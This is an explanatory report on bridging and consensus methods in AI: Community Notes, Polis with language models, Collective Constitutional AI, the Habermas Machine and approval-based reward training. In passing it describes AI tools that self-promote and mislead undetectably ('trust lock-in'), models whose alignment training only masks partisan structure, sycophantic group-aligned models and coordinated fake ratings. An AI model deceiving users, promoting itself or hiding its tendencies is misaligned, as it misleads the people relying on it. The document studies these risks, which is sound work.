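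Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works on AI for epistemics, which means building AI tools that help people and institutions find out what is true. It is interested mainly in incentives. *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which people expect public statements to be honest and look into suspicious ones, so speakers usually do better by being honest. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from speakers lying less because they know a correction will appear. Neither this prediction nor Ovadya's similar argument about feeds has been tested at scale.

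### Community notes for everything

The first of Forethought's five sketches would extend Community Notes to the whole web. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An AI system finds a questionable claim on a page and writes a short note, with a link to a longer report that gives sources.
2. A classifier predicts whether a large consensus of readers will find the note helpful. It takes into account where the claim appears, and therefore who is likely to read it.
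3. If the prediction is favourable, the browser displays the note beside the claim.
4. Readers react to the note, and their reactions serve as the check on the classifier.

On X, people rate a note before the public sees it. Forethought would show the note first and collect ratings afterward to save time, since the median AI note on X takes about six hours to get a first verdict. Early readers would therefore see notes that nobody has checked. If one reader in 100 rated notes and the system waited for 50 ratings before overruling its own prediction, 5,000 people would see a bad note before that happened. An article with 500 readers would collect only about five ratings, so the prediction would in effect be final.

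It is also unclear whether this would still be bridging. Forethought describes X's system as seeking approval across the political spectrum, but its own as seeking "a large consensus of readers". On a website where 95% of readers belong to one camp, a note can win 95% approval without any support from outside that camp. Correcting for this would require information about readers' viewpoints. Inferring those the way X does would require a record of each person's ratings of notes across many sites, which many people would not want a browser tool to keep.

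Forethought estimates that covering a tweet-length post, including deciding whether it needs a note, would take about 1,000 output tokens (the word fragments a language model produces). It puts the cost at $0.01 to $0.10 per post, which implies a price of $10 to $100 per million tokens. Forethought calls the 1,000 figure a very rough guess, and thinks 100 is probably too low and 10,000 probably too high. At those prices, that range gives a cost of $0.001 to $1 per post.

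The calculation includes only the tokens the model writes, but checking a claim also involves reading. If the model read five sources of 5,000 tokens each, and input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, reading would add $0.05 to $0.50, five times the original estimate. Supernotes also generated 100 candidate notes per post, which at about 70 tokens each would add another $0.07 to $0.70.

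| Item | Tokens | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 1,000 written | $0.01–$0.10 |
| Reading five sources | 25,000 read | $0.05–$0.50 |
| Writing 100 drafts | 7,000 written | $0.07–$0.70 |
| Total | | $0.13–$1.30 |

Forethought's conclusion still holds with these additions. Even at $1.30, the tool would cost only about 0.13 cents per reader for a post with 1,000 readers. For a post with ten readers, it would cost 13 cents each, so the tool would be cheap only for popular material. Forethought itself says the cost would be trivial only for content with thousands of readers.

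Human attention is scarcer. AI notes on X needed about 304 ratings for each one that reached Helpful status, or about two and a half hours of volunteers' time, assuming 30 seconds per rating. The classifier is supposed to reduce the need for ratings, but it has to learn from them first and would need new ones as subjects changed.

### Are adoption and trust the harder problems?

Forethought thinks the technical obstacles to this tool are smaller than the social ones, which are whether people will use it and whether they will trust good versions and distrust bad ones. The history of Community Notes supports the concern about use. Community Notes reached many people because Twitter built it into a service they already used, and Meta could do the same, but people have to be persuaded to install a browser tool. Forethought suggests working through existing platforms, or selling an "epistemic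 guardian angel" to the kind of customer who buys antivirus software.

The record of AI note writers on X gives less support to the idea that the technical side is nearly solved. AI can clearly write notes that people find helpful, but these notes draw about as many complaints of inaccuracy as human notes do, and some correct posts that were jokes.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* comes closer to this view. It considers what happens when AI does much of the work of building such tools, and lists compute and ground truth (a dependable signal of whether a tool's output is good) as likely bottlenecks alongside adoption and trust. Coding tools improved quickly partly because programs are easy to test, and forecasting tools can learn from how events turn out, but many other judgments have no such test.

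Forethought identifies two risks. In "epistemic misalignment", a powerful tool steers people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. In "trust lock-in", a tool keeps a reputation it doesn't deserve by recommending itself and disparaging rivals. Forethought regards lock-in as the central concern for tools that track misinformation. Building a good tracker currently takes editorial judgment, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If AI could supply the labour, anyone with enough computing power could build a convincing one. Forethought recommends open designs that outsiders can audit.

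That emphasis seems too narrow for "community notes for everything". Forethought warns that, in conceptual research, training AI on what people find helpful could easily reward persuasiveness. The classifier in its own sketch would learn from the same signal, and auditing its predictions wouldn't show where readers are wrong.

### Designs that check sources and track records

Most of Forethought's other sketches would assess something other than readers' approval. Reliability tracking, for example, would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did. Forethought estimates the cost at between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It worries that the scores would encourage people to say only boring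 things, which is also a weakness of bridging.

Provenance tracing would break a document into claims and follow each one back through its citations. A reader who saw a crime statistic in an article could follow it to a press release, then to a study, then to the data. The software would score the sources at each step and flag circular citations. A related proposal, the full epistemic stack, adds a record of the arguments made for and against each claim. It keeps this record separate from any verdict, so that people and applications can judge the same evidence by their own standards of trust.

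| Design | What the software assesses | Where it needs agreement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Whether readers will find a note helpful | Throughout | Sketch, though AI already writes notes on X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Whether a sentence misleads or misrepresents a source | Only on what counts as misleading | Early versions, not yet part of ordinary reading software |
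| Reliability tracking | Whether someone's past statements held up | On disputed facts | Early prototypes |
| Provenance tracing | Where a claim came from | On which sources deserve trust | Sketch |
| Full epistemic stack | The evidence and arguments around a claim | On what the positions are, not on which is right | Sketch, with prototypes of some parts |

Forethought's fifth sketch is a set of tests for bias, flattery and manipulation in AI systems, and needs no agreement among readers either.

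Software that follows citations can reject a false statistic that both camps like, and support an accurate one that a camp dislikes. But Forethought notes that errors could accumulate when a language model works through a series of steps. If the model read each link in a five-link chain correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole chain right only 77% of the time. The cost per reader can also be prohibitive. Highlighting misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads could take 3 million tokens an hour, or $30 to $300 at the prices implied by the estimate for notes. Forethought allows that cheaper models could reduce this to about $1.

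A chain of citations also has to end at a source that some people may reject. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users of reliability tracking choose which sources to trust. That is reasonable for a private research tool, but two camps could then receive opposite verdicts on the same politician. A platform that shows everyone the same note can't avoid the disagreement this way. It might still use bridging to decide which notes to display, while provenance software shows raters whether a cited page supports the note. The full epistemic stack allows this combination, since its records could feed systems like Community Notes.

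### Language models in public consultations

Public consultations require "broad listening", in which one person takes in many perspectives. Weyl and Tang point out that this is still slow and expensive, even though broadcasting has become cheap. They hope that language models will let people answer in their own words instead of voting on short statements, and will then condense the answers for others. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, already lets users question an AI agent that represents a group's views. Takahiro Anno used it to visualise voters' opinions when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He won more than 150,000 votes as a relatively unknown candidate, but he also campaigned with a round-the-clock AI avatar on YouTube, so his result is weak evidence for the effect of any one tool.

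In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) examined what language models could do for Polis. The group included staff from The Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic, whose model Claude they used. Writing a good report on a Polis conversation took experts dozens of hours, and the group wanted to reduce that time without taking decisions away from participants. Most of their tests used a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents had taken part.

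Small, Vendrov and colleagues rated sorting statements into topics as the safest use. Claude produced sensible topics and subtopics, and people can easily correct a wrong label. Summaries are riskier because a model can invent details or favour one side. Claude's first summaries, written from small batches of statements, were vague. In one, it wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which leaves the group's views unclear. A version of Claude that could read the whole conversation at once did much better, and correctly described a more progressive and a more conservative group. The researchers judged the results themselves, against their own analysis, so this was a pilot and not an independent test.

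They suggest asking participants to rate the summaries. They also propose a demanding test of quality, in which someone who has read only the summary tries to predict how people voted. Software could identify the statements or participants that a summary represents worst.

Claude also wrote new statements that both groups might support, such as "Education and connectivity for all ages matter". Nobody voted on these statements, but this one would probably score well without resolving any disagreement, like the invented statement about later buses. A model used to find consensus could fill a conversation with such statements.

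The researchers gave a language model some of a participant's past votes and asked whether the person would agree with another statement. The model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. Such predictions could help estimate missing votes, which make up more than 90% of the vote matrix in large conversations.

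A model can be well calibrated overall but predict poorly for a minority. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance of agreement in 1,000 cases. If 92% of 900 typical participants agree and only 72% of 100 unusual ones do, the overall rate is still 90%. Small, Vendrov and colleagues recognise that people with unusual combinations of opinions may be misrepresented, and they reject replacing participants with simulations on ethical and practical grounds.

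They also had Claude vote as if it were a participant in the Bowling Green conversation. Its votes were significantly closer to those of the progressive group, though it passed less often than that group did. The finding applies to a 2023 model, but an organiser can use the same method with any model, comparing its votes with those of real participants before trusting it to summarise their views.

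The work also changed their advice on moderation. They now think moderators should remove only abusive statements and leave duplicates to the software, which could give near-identical statements less weight so that they distort the Polis map less. However, the numerical representations they used to compare statements were almost identical for a claim and its opposite, so the software would also have to use the votes.

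### Bowling Green in 2025

Seven years after the first conversation, Bowling Green and the surrounding Warren County held a much larger one about the area's future to 2050. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, it ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. After it closed, Google's Jigsaw unit used Sensemaker, a tool it had built on the Gemini model, to group the ideas by theme, measure how much agreement each attracted and produce a web report. This took minutes, where people would have needed days or weeks. It was Jigsaw's first large-scale use of Sensemaker in a live consultation.

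Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 7,890 participants, who submitted 3,940 ideas and gave 1,034,868 responses. The average participant responded to about 131 ideas, which is a lot for one person but only 3.3% of the total, so nearly 97% of the matrix was empty. Each idea received about 263 responses on average.

PBS reported that about 10% of Bowling Green's residents took part. That figure is based on the city's population, but the consultation covered the whole county, so the true share is lower if many participants lived outside the city. Turnout was still remarkable for a local consultation. Doug Gorman, the county's elected chief executive, told PBS that an ordinary town hall on such subjects would draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. But the participants were self-selected, as in vTaiwan.

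Residents strongly supported more arts venues, festivals and museums. They also wanted better roads and traffic flow, more paths for walking and cycling, and perhaps a rail service. Traffic and development had already been points of consensus in 2018. Sensemaker's clearest contribution was to organise thousands of ideas quickly. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that the ideas were sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

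Bowling Green therefore put two parts of the process into practice, using Polis for voting and a language model for topics and summaries. Small, Vendrov and colleagues had explored riskier uses, such as filling in missing votes and writing consensus statements, but only in pilots on old data. They had also recommended letting participants correct the summary within the same conversation, which wasn't possible in Bowling Green because Sensemaker processed the responses after voting closed.

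Turning the results into policy still took a lot of human work. Local leaders used them to choose priorities and recommend projects, and planners did further analysis to fit residents' preferences into the categories of a formal development plan. They combined the votes with the deliberations of working groups, much as vTaiwan's organisers had combined Polis with meetings. The consultation has since inspired a national project, "We the People", started by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, WNKY reported in *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. The project aims to take the approach to every congressional district, where there may be less common ground on immigration or guns than there was on roads and festivals.

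## Cross-group agreement as a target for training AI

Warren County's planners could weigh residents' votes against other considerations before acting on them. Chatbot developers instead convert human approval into a score and adjust the model until its answers score higher, so it matters a great deal whose approval goes into the score.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model predicts which of two answers annotators will prefer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives the standard formula:

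Probability of preferring A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Each answer has one score, and the formula has no term for the annotator. If two groups of annotators consistently disagree, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared set of preferences.

In an invented example, 70 annotators from a large camp and 30 from a small one judge two answers to a question about a disputed policy. Answer A argues for the large camp's position, while Answer B explains both positions and where they overlap.

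| | Large camp | Small camp | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Find A acceptable | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Find B acceptable | 60% | 70% | 63% |

A reward model fitted to these preferences scores A 0.36 higher than B, because σ(0.36) is 0.59. Developers then train the model to maximise this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the trained model will give answer A about 97% of the time, even though only a 59% majority preferred it.

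A bridging reward could score an answer by the lower of its acceptance rates in the two camps, or by the product of the two rates. Answer A, accepted by 90% of one camp and 10% of the other, scores 0.10 by the first rule and 0.09 by the second. Answer B, with rates of 60% and 70%, scores 0.60 and 0.42, so it wins by either rule. Both rules need more information than developers normally collect. Developers would have to know or infer each annotator's camp, and a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the annotator could have accepted the one they didn't choose.

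Two studies offer evidence that real reward models serve some groups badly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to fix this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language. Averaging may not be the main cause, though, since the choice of annotators and the text a model first learned from could produce the same pattern.

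### Collective Constitutional AI

Developers can also apply bridging to the written rules behind the training. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles called a constitution, and developers train on its choices. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, therefore asked members of the public to write a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

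1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not selected by race. They excluded people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted in Polis on 21 opening statements and on one another's suggestions. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
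3. Moderators removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way of doing so.
4. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
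5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard constitution, keeping everything else the same.

The last statement to qualify had a group-informed consensus of 0.723, which corresponds to 85% agreement in each of two groups. This was only slightly above the median statement's score of 0.70. Participants agreed about most things, and the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points on the median statement. Ranking by total approval might therefore have produced a similar constitution. Huang and colleagues didn't train a third model using that ranking, so their experiment tests public input much more than bridging.

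About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then compared the models:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
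| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings summarise how often human raters preferred each model. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the Standard model had a small advantage on harmlessness, which Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. (They label this row "harmfulness" in their own table but discuss it as harmlessness.)

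The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility, though Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

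The two models also responded differently to controversial questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. On survey questions about political opinions, the Public model seems to have refused more often. In every political group, its answers matched those of Americans less closely than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Both patterns are consistent with principles that favour objectivity, but the moon landing question was one of several that the researchers wrote to bring out differences.

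The model trained on the public's constitution had less measured bias than the one trained on the constitution by Anthropic's researchers, similar abilities and a slightly worse harmlessness rating. These results don't support the claim, made by a speaker in a transcript published by the Taiwanese government office PDIS, that Anthropic had shown its researchers' constitution "pales in comparison" with the public's.

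### Writing statements that a group will endorse

Another line of research trains a model to write statements that people with different views can agree on. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their views on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 consensus statements from a group's opinions. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft.

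To choose a draft, Bakker and colleagues combined the individual predictions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns several people's satisfaction into one number:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Each u is one person's predicted agreement, and α determines how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0 it gives the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, which ranks drafts in the same order as multiplying everyone's scores. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented group of five:

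| Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft S: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Draft T: 0.7 from everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Polis's formula resembles the middle column, except that Polis multiplies the agreement rates of opinion groups, not the scores of individuals.

The formula made no reliable difference to either average or lowest agreement. Drafts chosen by the ordinary average already got more agreement from the group's least satisfied member than the alternatives did. A selection rule can only matter if the drafts differ enough, and these may not have, since all 16 came from a model that had read everyone's opinions.

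Bakker and colleagues found that participants preferred the chosen statements to those from models that had only been prompted more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred their favourite AI statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had divided the group, at least one AI statement won everyone's support in 40.8% of cases. When some people's opinions were left out of the drafting without their knowledge, their agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular group's opinions and were not just agreeable prose.

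### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind developed this approach into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people. Participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions privately and ranked several AI drafts. They then criticised the winning draft, and the system used the criticisms to write new drafts for a second vote.

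The system holds a simulated election before showing anyone a draft. Its reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. Using rankings instead of scores avoids comparing how strongly different people feel. The system's developers explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that such comparisons are questionable and may favour people who exaggerate. In their tests of separate components, the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

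| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | AI preferred 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the initial one | Revised preferred 64–68% of the time |
| Group agreement after the AI process | Rose by about 8 percentage points |
| Group agreement after only reading others' opinions | No significant change |
| Groups entirely on one side, before and after | 22.8%, then 38.6% |

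Group agreement here is the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. The last row comes from one of three main sets of participants, and the other two showed similar shifts.

The AI's advantage over human mediators is modest. The mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. The AI also wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the private process of collecting views and proposing a compromise may explain the convergence better than anything special about AI.

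Tessler and colleagues repeated the process with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. They found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions. The participants heard no expert testimony, so greater agreement didn't mean they were better informed.

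### Why the simulated election isn't bridging

The 2026 paper gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. The method compares every pair of candidates by counting how many people rank one above the other. A candidate that beats each of the others wins. Suppose three people in a group rank the drafts P, Q, R, and two rank them R, Q, P. Draft P beats both Q and R by three votes to two, so it wins even though two people put it last. A bridging rule that judged each draft by its worse ranking in the two camps would choose Q, everyone's second choice.

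The simulated election also has no opinion groups or viewpoint factors. It gives each person's predicted ranking equal weight, whether a draft's supporters usually disagree or think alike. So although bridging and the Habermas Machine would look similar to participants, bridging gives a permanent minority something close to a veto, while the Habermas Machine's election lets a majority of three outvote that minority every time.

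This didn't usually happen in the experiments. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that minorities criticised the first drafts and the system took their criticisms into account. The voting rule doesn't guarantee this protection, though, because it came from the drafting. After the discussions, participants' own positions moved more towards the majority's than the minority's.

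### Reward models that require cross-group approval

A more direct test would train a reward model to predict approval in each opinion group, then train a chatbot to give answers that score well in every group. Published tests of this are hard to find, and most recent experiments have tried related ideas. Li and colleagues' plan to train AI note writers on community feedback comes close but is still a proposal.

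*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a stricter rule than the Habermas Machine while the statement is being written. The software extends several partial statements, scores each by how well it suits the least satisfied participant, and keeps only the best. A compromise can therefore survive even if the majority would have preferred another opening. But the method searches for one statement for a known set of people and doesn't train the model to behave differently with everyone else. It also protects individuals rather than groups, so a single participant who objects to everything could determine the result.

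*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts with a separate reward for each group. One version of this reward compares the chatbot's ranking of a set of options with the ranking a second model predicts for that group, scoring them from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact reversal. The training target is bridging or not depending on how developers combine the rewards. Using the lowest reward or the product would be bridging, while averaging would let a gain in one group make up for a loss in another.

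Researchers have also moved away from bridging and toward majority rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a voting rule that follows majority preferences more faithfully than ordinary RLHF does. In the example with 100 annotators, this rule would always choose Answer A. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds majority rule into the training of a model that writes consensus statements. The model receives a reward of 1 if its statement matches the majority position and 0 if it doesn't. It is also rewarded for format and for resisting hidden instructions meant to alter the statement.

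The other approach is to give each group its own model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies models trained to give a demographic group's most common survey answers. Its training method discards questions whose most common answer is the same in every group, because they don't help distinguish the groups. A bridging method would prioritize those questions because they show agreement across groups. Separate models don't force a compromise on anyone, but as the paper's title suggests, they may tell people what their group already thinks.

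Bridging has been tested more directly on statements written by people. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used two bridging rules. One ranked each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, and the other adapted the note score from Community Notes. Neither rule was used to train a model, but developers could use statements chosen this way as written principles, as Anthropic did with the results from Polis.

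### Vague principles and evasive answers

People with opposing views can easily agree that a chatbot should be "as unbiased and objective as possible", a phrase from the Public constitution, but disagree about which answers are biased. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* distinguishes the answer a principle favours from the answer a human or machine annotator chooses. In Constitutional AI, a model makes that choice, and the vaguer the principle the public agrees on, the more the model decides.

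Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that their constitution doesn't explain what to do when principles conflict. They suggest that future participants could judge specific cases or see examples of a model's behaviour before voting. This would give clearer guidance but probably less consensus. A principle supported by 90% of each of two groups would score 0.81 and easily qualify, but a particular application approved by 80% of one group and 30% of the other would score only 0.24. People would at least see the disagreement before training, while they could still decide what to do about it.

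Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, found a related problem in data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites but also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest taking the topic into account when ranking. A reward model already does this to some extent because it compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't rank a question about gardening above one about abortion. It could still favour an evasive answer about abortion that neither side objects to.

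The Habermas Machine's developers warn that larger groups might get "short, bland statements". They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the results in two more stages. People could check the statement from their own table, which would be impossible with a thousand opinions at once. But a 20% minority, spread evenly, would have only two people at each table, so under a majority-based voting rule it could lose at every table in the first stage.

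### Who takes part

Huang and colleagues consulted Americans who already knew something about generative AI. People in another country might have chosen different principles, and users there would get a model trained on American preferences if it followed the Public constitution. A representative sample also doesn't guarantee that Polis will find every important group. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten participants, and the software would probably place them in larger groups, where their objections would hardly affect the score.

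Huang and colleagues respond that developers should state which public a model represents and repeat the process with other publics. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them was fair. This argument supports consultation more than it supports any particular constitution. It also makes the organisers' decisions more important, including what moderators remove and where the cutoff falls. Palomo Hernández examines similar choices in the Habermas Machine and what its built-in norms mean for democratic deliberation.

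Researchers also dispute whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. That reply works for written statements, but a chatbot sometimes has to choose between helping with a request and refusing it.

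### Rights that a majority may reject

Bridging protects small groups from principles they oppose, but it doesn't help them win protections that the large group opposes. If 98% of a minority and 55% of the majority supported a rule against demeaning that minority, the rule would score 0.54 and fall below the Public constitution's cutoff. Anthropic's Standard constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose authority doesn't depend on a new vote each time someone trains a model.

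The best evidence against this objection is that the Public model had lower bias scores. Participants also supported a principle about accommodating people with disabilities, so a consensus process can serve a minority when most people sympathise with it. Less popular minorities might not get the same support. Developers could set some rights as fixed requirements and let the public decide the rest, but they would then need to justify those rights on grounds other than consensus.

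### Approval, safety and truth

Neither Bakker and colleagues nor Tessler and colleagues trained their systems to check facts. Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed or harmful opinions may produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and assumes they are already informed.

Approval is even weaker evidence about how a model works internally. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as the model processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier could tell which was which about 93.5% of the time. The paper concludes that alignment training makes the model appear neutral while leaving this partisan structure intact. Raters from both parties could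 therefore approve of a model's answers without knowing how it might behave in other situations. However, any model that understands politics needs to recognise partisan language, so the structure alone doesn't prove that its behaviour is biased.

Oversight becomes harder as the number of participants grows. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that people can't easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI invented. They suggest having other AI systems criticise the summary or debate its accuracy, and dividing the work into parts small enough for people to check. These methods would add evidence that approval doesn't provide, but developers would still need to test separately for dangerous behaviour.

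Collective Constitutional AI may be a better way to get truthful answers than asking both camps to approve each answer. Its participants agreed on a general standard, that a model should be objective, and the model then explained the evidence for the moon landing. People who would reject a particular conclusion may still support the standard that leads to it. But the standard only helps if the model can judge the evidence correctly, and the participants' votes don't measure that ability.

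## How well bridging resists manipulation

Platforms that use cross-group approval to decide which notes to display, and developers who train models on it, need that approval to be genuine. Anyone with enough accounts can fake approval in a simple vote, but with bridging the accounts must also appear to disagree with one another.

Note A from the earlier worked example illustrates the difference. Eight raters at +0.5 on the viewpoint axis find it helpful, and two at −0.5 don't. The table uses the same simplified model to show how further ratings would affect the note.

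| Further ratings | Approval | Note score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.28 |
| 3 helpful, from +0.5 | 85% | 0.29 |
| 100 helpful, from +0.5 | 98% | 0.32 |
| 1 helpful, from −0.5 | 82% | 0.41 |

Three more supporters would have carried Note A past Twitter's old 84% rule. Under bridging, even a hundred more from the same camp leave it short of 0.40, because the model attributes most of their approval to shared viewpoint. One supporter from the other camp is enough. (On X, a note with so few ratings would need more help than this. According to Selvam and colleagues, the live system applies the same total penalty to every note, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

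The algorithm is vulnerable to manipulation because it infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, and contributors choose which notes to rate and how to rate them. An account that consistently rates like a conservative gets a conservative's viewpoint factor, whoever runs it. Coordinated accounts can therefore pose as opponents to produce apparent agreement, which Selvam and colleagues call "synthetic consensus."

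An attacker needs this kind of disguise to get X to display a poor note, but not to get it to hide a good one.

### Getting a poor note shown

Selvam and colleagues measured how far synthetic consensus could move note scores. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam is a former intern on the team. They had an interest in presenting the problem as manageable, and they also designed the main defence that the paper recommends. But the results are unflattering to X, and outsiders can check them against X's public code and data. The researchers ran every test in simulation.

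The first test was whether simulated accounts could acquire chosen viewpoints. Each of 100 accounts rated 100 existing notes roughly as a person with its intended viewpoint would. The intended positions ranged from −0.5 to +0.5, and the resulting positions ranged from −0.4 to +0.4. That covers both sides of the axis but not the extremes, since real raters range from about −1 to +1.

For notes less than two weeks old, the researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each would need to pass 0.40. They added ratings one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the score most. The next table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above.

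| Starting note score | Attackers' viewpoints within ±0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints within ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper reports that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median were vulnerable if attackers can occupy any position a real rater holds, and 7.0% if they are limited to the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe, and most of the vulnerable ones were already close to the threshold. If nine in ten notes score below 0.40, the table implies that roughly half of those between 0.24 and 0.40 could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings.

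Selvam and colleagues call the low-scoring notes "lower quality", but some accurate notes also score low because few people on one side have rated them. The 10.7% therefore measures how easily attackers could change the algorithm's decision, not how many falsehoods they could get published.

Manipulating one note would cost an estimated $30.50. That covers ten prepaid phone plans at $3 each, because X requires a verified phone number, and ten ratings at 5 cents each, based on ten seconds' work per rating at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the work of establishing the accounts' viewpoints, which would add $50 at the same rate if each account first rated 100 notes, as in the simulation. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. Even so, $80.50 is very little for a political campaign or a government, and an attacker could reuse the accounts.

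These figures apply only to the core model. An attacker would also have to get past X's other safeguards and then keep the note on display. Publicly visible notes attract more ratings, which can remove a poor note's Helpful status.

### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a rating of "not helpful" can increase a note's score. In the earlier example, Note C has a score of 0.33, with ten "helpful" ratings from raters at +0.5 and no other ratings. If a rater at +1.0 marks it "helpful", the score rises to 0.39, but if the same rater marks it "not helpful", the score rises to 0.57.

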